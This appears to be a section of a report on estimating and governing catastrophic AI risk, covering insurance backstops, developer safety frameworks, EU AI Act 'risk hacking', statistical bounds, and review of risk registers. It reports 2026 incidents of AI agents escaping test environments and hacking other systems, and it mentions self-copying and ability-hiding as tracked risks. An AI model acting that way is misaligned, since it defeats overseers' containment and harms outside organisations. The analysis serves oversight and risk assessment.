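Some researchers have proposed a public backstop for the largest losses from AI. Congress created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government now pays most of an insurer's losses above a set amount. A backstop for AI would make cover easier to buy, but it would not provide an estimate of how likely those losses are. If the government charged too little for it, developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster, since taxpayers would bear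 much of the cost.

### Criteria in developers' safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that link safeguards to capabilities. If a model shows a dangerous capability in testing, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. This avoids the need to estimate a probability, but Murray and colleagues point out that the company then cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough.

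Choosing which AI abilities to test is like choosing which events to treat as credible at a nuclear plant. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for the catastrophic risks developers must assess, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

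OpenAI uses "measurable" to mean that somebody can build a test of the capability that closely tracks the potential for harm. This doesn't require loss data, and OpenAI tracks AI-assisted biological weapons even though they have no loss history. The criterion excludes harms for which nobody has a good test, however large they might be.

There is a good case for fully tracking only the risks that can be measured. A company cannot apply a threshold it cannot measure, and outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept its word. Staff who try to guard against every imaginable harm may also neglect the ones they can test for. OpenAI keeps a second list of research categories, including AI systems that copy themselves or hide their abilities, which it considers potentially severe but not yet ready for full tracking. This is better than dropping them, as long as someone is required to develop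 the missing tests.

Companies could treat a risk they cannot yet measure as a reason to wait, as TEPCO did when the source of the Jogan tsunami was unsettled. They also disagree about which risks to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. These choices suggest that the decision depends on judgement as well as on the available tests. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable could exclude more risks than its requirement that they be measurable, because a slow harm may be easy to measure and still not qualify.

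### When "never observed" becomes zero

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance gives a method for calculating risk. Companies often have to assess their own systems, and a lower rating means fewer duties.

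A company could define probability as the share of past cases in which the harm occurred. If the harm has never occurred, its probability is zero, and multiplying that by any severity gives a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient definition "risk hacking", and warn that this one gives companies a reason to collect little data, since they won't observe harms they don't look for.

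When no harm has been observed, the share of AI uses that caused harm is zero, while a Bayesian estimate stays above zero because it starts from a prior. Frequentist methods can also give a nonzero figure. The rule of three, for example, gives an upper bound of about 3% per use after 100 uses without harm, and 0.003% after 100,000. If regulators required this bound instead of the observed share, companies that collected less data would have to report a higher risk, so they would have an incentive to collect more data rather than less.

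The estimate also depends on the unit, since a tiny chance of harm per conversation can add up to a large one per year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that companies report estimates under several definitions. They also read the Act as putting severity first, because some of its bans apply however unlikely the harm is. On that reading, an assessor would first ask how bad the harm could be, and could start without a historical record.

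### The 2026 agent incidents as data

The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems, give modellers some data on the early steps of a runaway-agent scenario. To estimate a rate, modellers also need the number of runs. If a developer found two escapes in 10,000 test runs, the rate would be 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 2,500 if its monitoring caught only half of them. That rate might not apply to ordinary use, where agents may work under different safeguards. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports through a neutral body because companies were reluctant to give them directly to regulators. A similar body for AI could collect the number of runs along with the number of escapes.

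Companies that had no worst case for a runaway agent may also start using these incidents as one, and plan for a break-in of the same size plus a margin. The Bank of England did much the same for pension funds after the 2022 bond crisis. But if there have been three such incidents and nine more follow, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the nine will be worse than all of the first three, even if agents and safeguards stay the same. The chance is higher if agents become more capable and safeguards do not improve.

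Investigators can learn more from an incident by asking why the damage stopped where it did. If a safeguard stopped the AI agent, they can test whether the safeguard would work again. If the agent stopped only because it had finished its task, nothing else limited the damage, and the agent might do more damage in its next task.

### Checking a developer's risk register

Suppose a developer's risk register contains the entry "Agent escapes from testing: unlikely; worst case, one outside company hacked". A reviewer can start by asking where "one" comes from. If it comes from the 2026 incidents, the developer has based its worst case on past events. The developer may have a better reason, such as a network that physically prevents an agent from reaching a second target, and the reviewer can test whether it does.

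A claim that an AI escape is "unlikely" needs a unit and a source. A reviewer can ask whether it means unlikely per test run or per year, how many runs there were, and whether anyone would have noticed an escape. If the estimate came from a risk model, the reviewer can ask whether the steps were independent and how the model allowed for escape routes that nobody had listed.

The larger cases that staff considered and dropped are harder to find, because they usually don't appear in the register. UBS's staff discarded their harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and a reviewer who saw only the finished stress test would not have known. A developer could keep a record of such decisions, as in this invented example:

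| Larger case | Who dropped it | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies itself to outside servers | Head of security | No model has passed the copying test | A model completes half of the test |
| One fault affects agents at 1,000 customers | Product team | "Unrealistic" | Nothing listed |

The reviewer can check the first decision against the test results and see when it will expire. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking assumptions this way and reopening them when a much stronger model or a new kind of attack appears, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

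The second decision contains nothing the reviewer can check. The people who made it would have had to delay their own product if they had accepted the case. They may still be right, but somebody without a stake in the release should look at the decision again. The reviewer should be equally independent, and participants in the workshop wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they sell services to.
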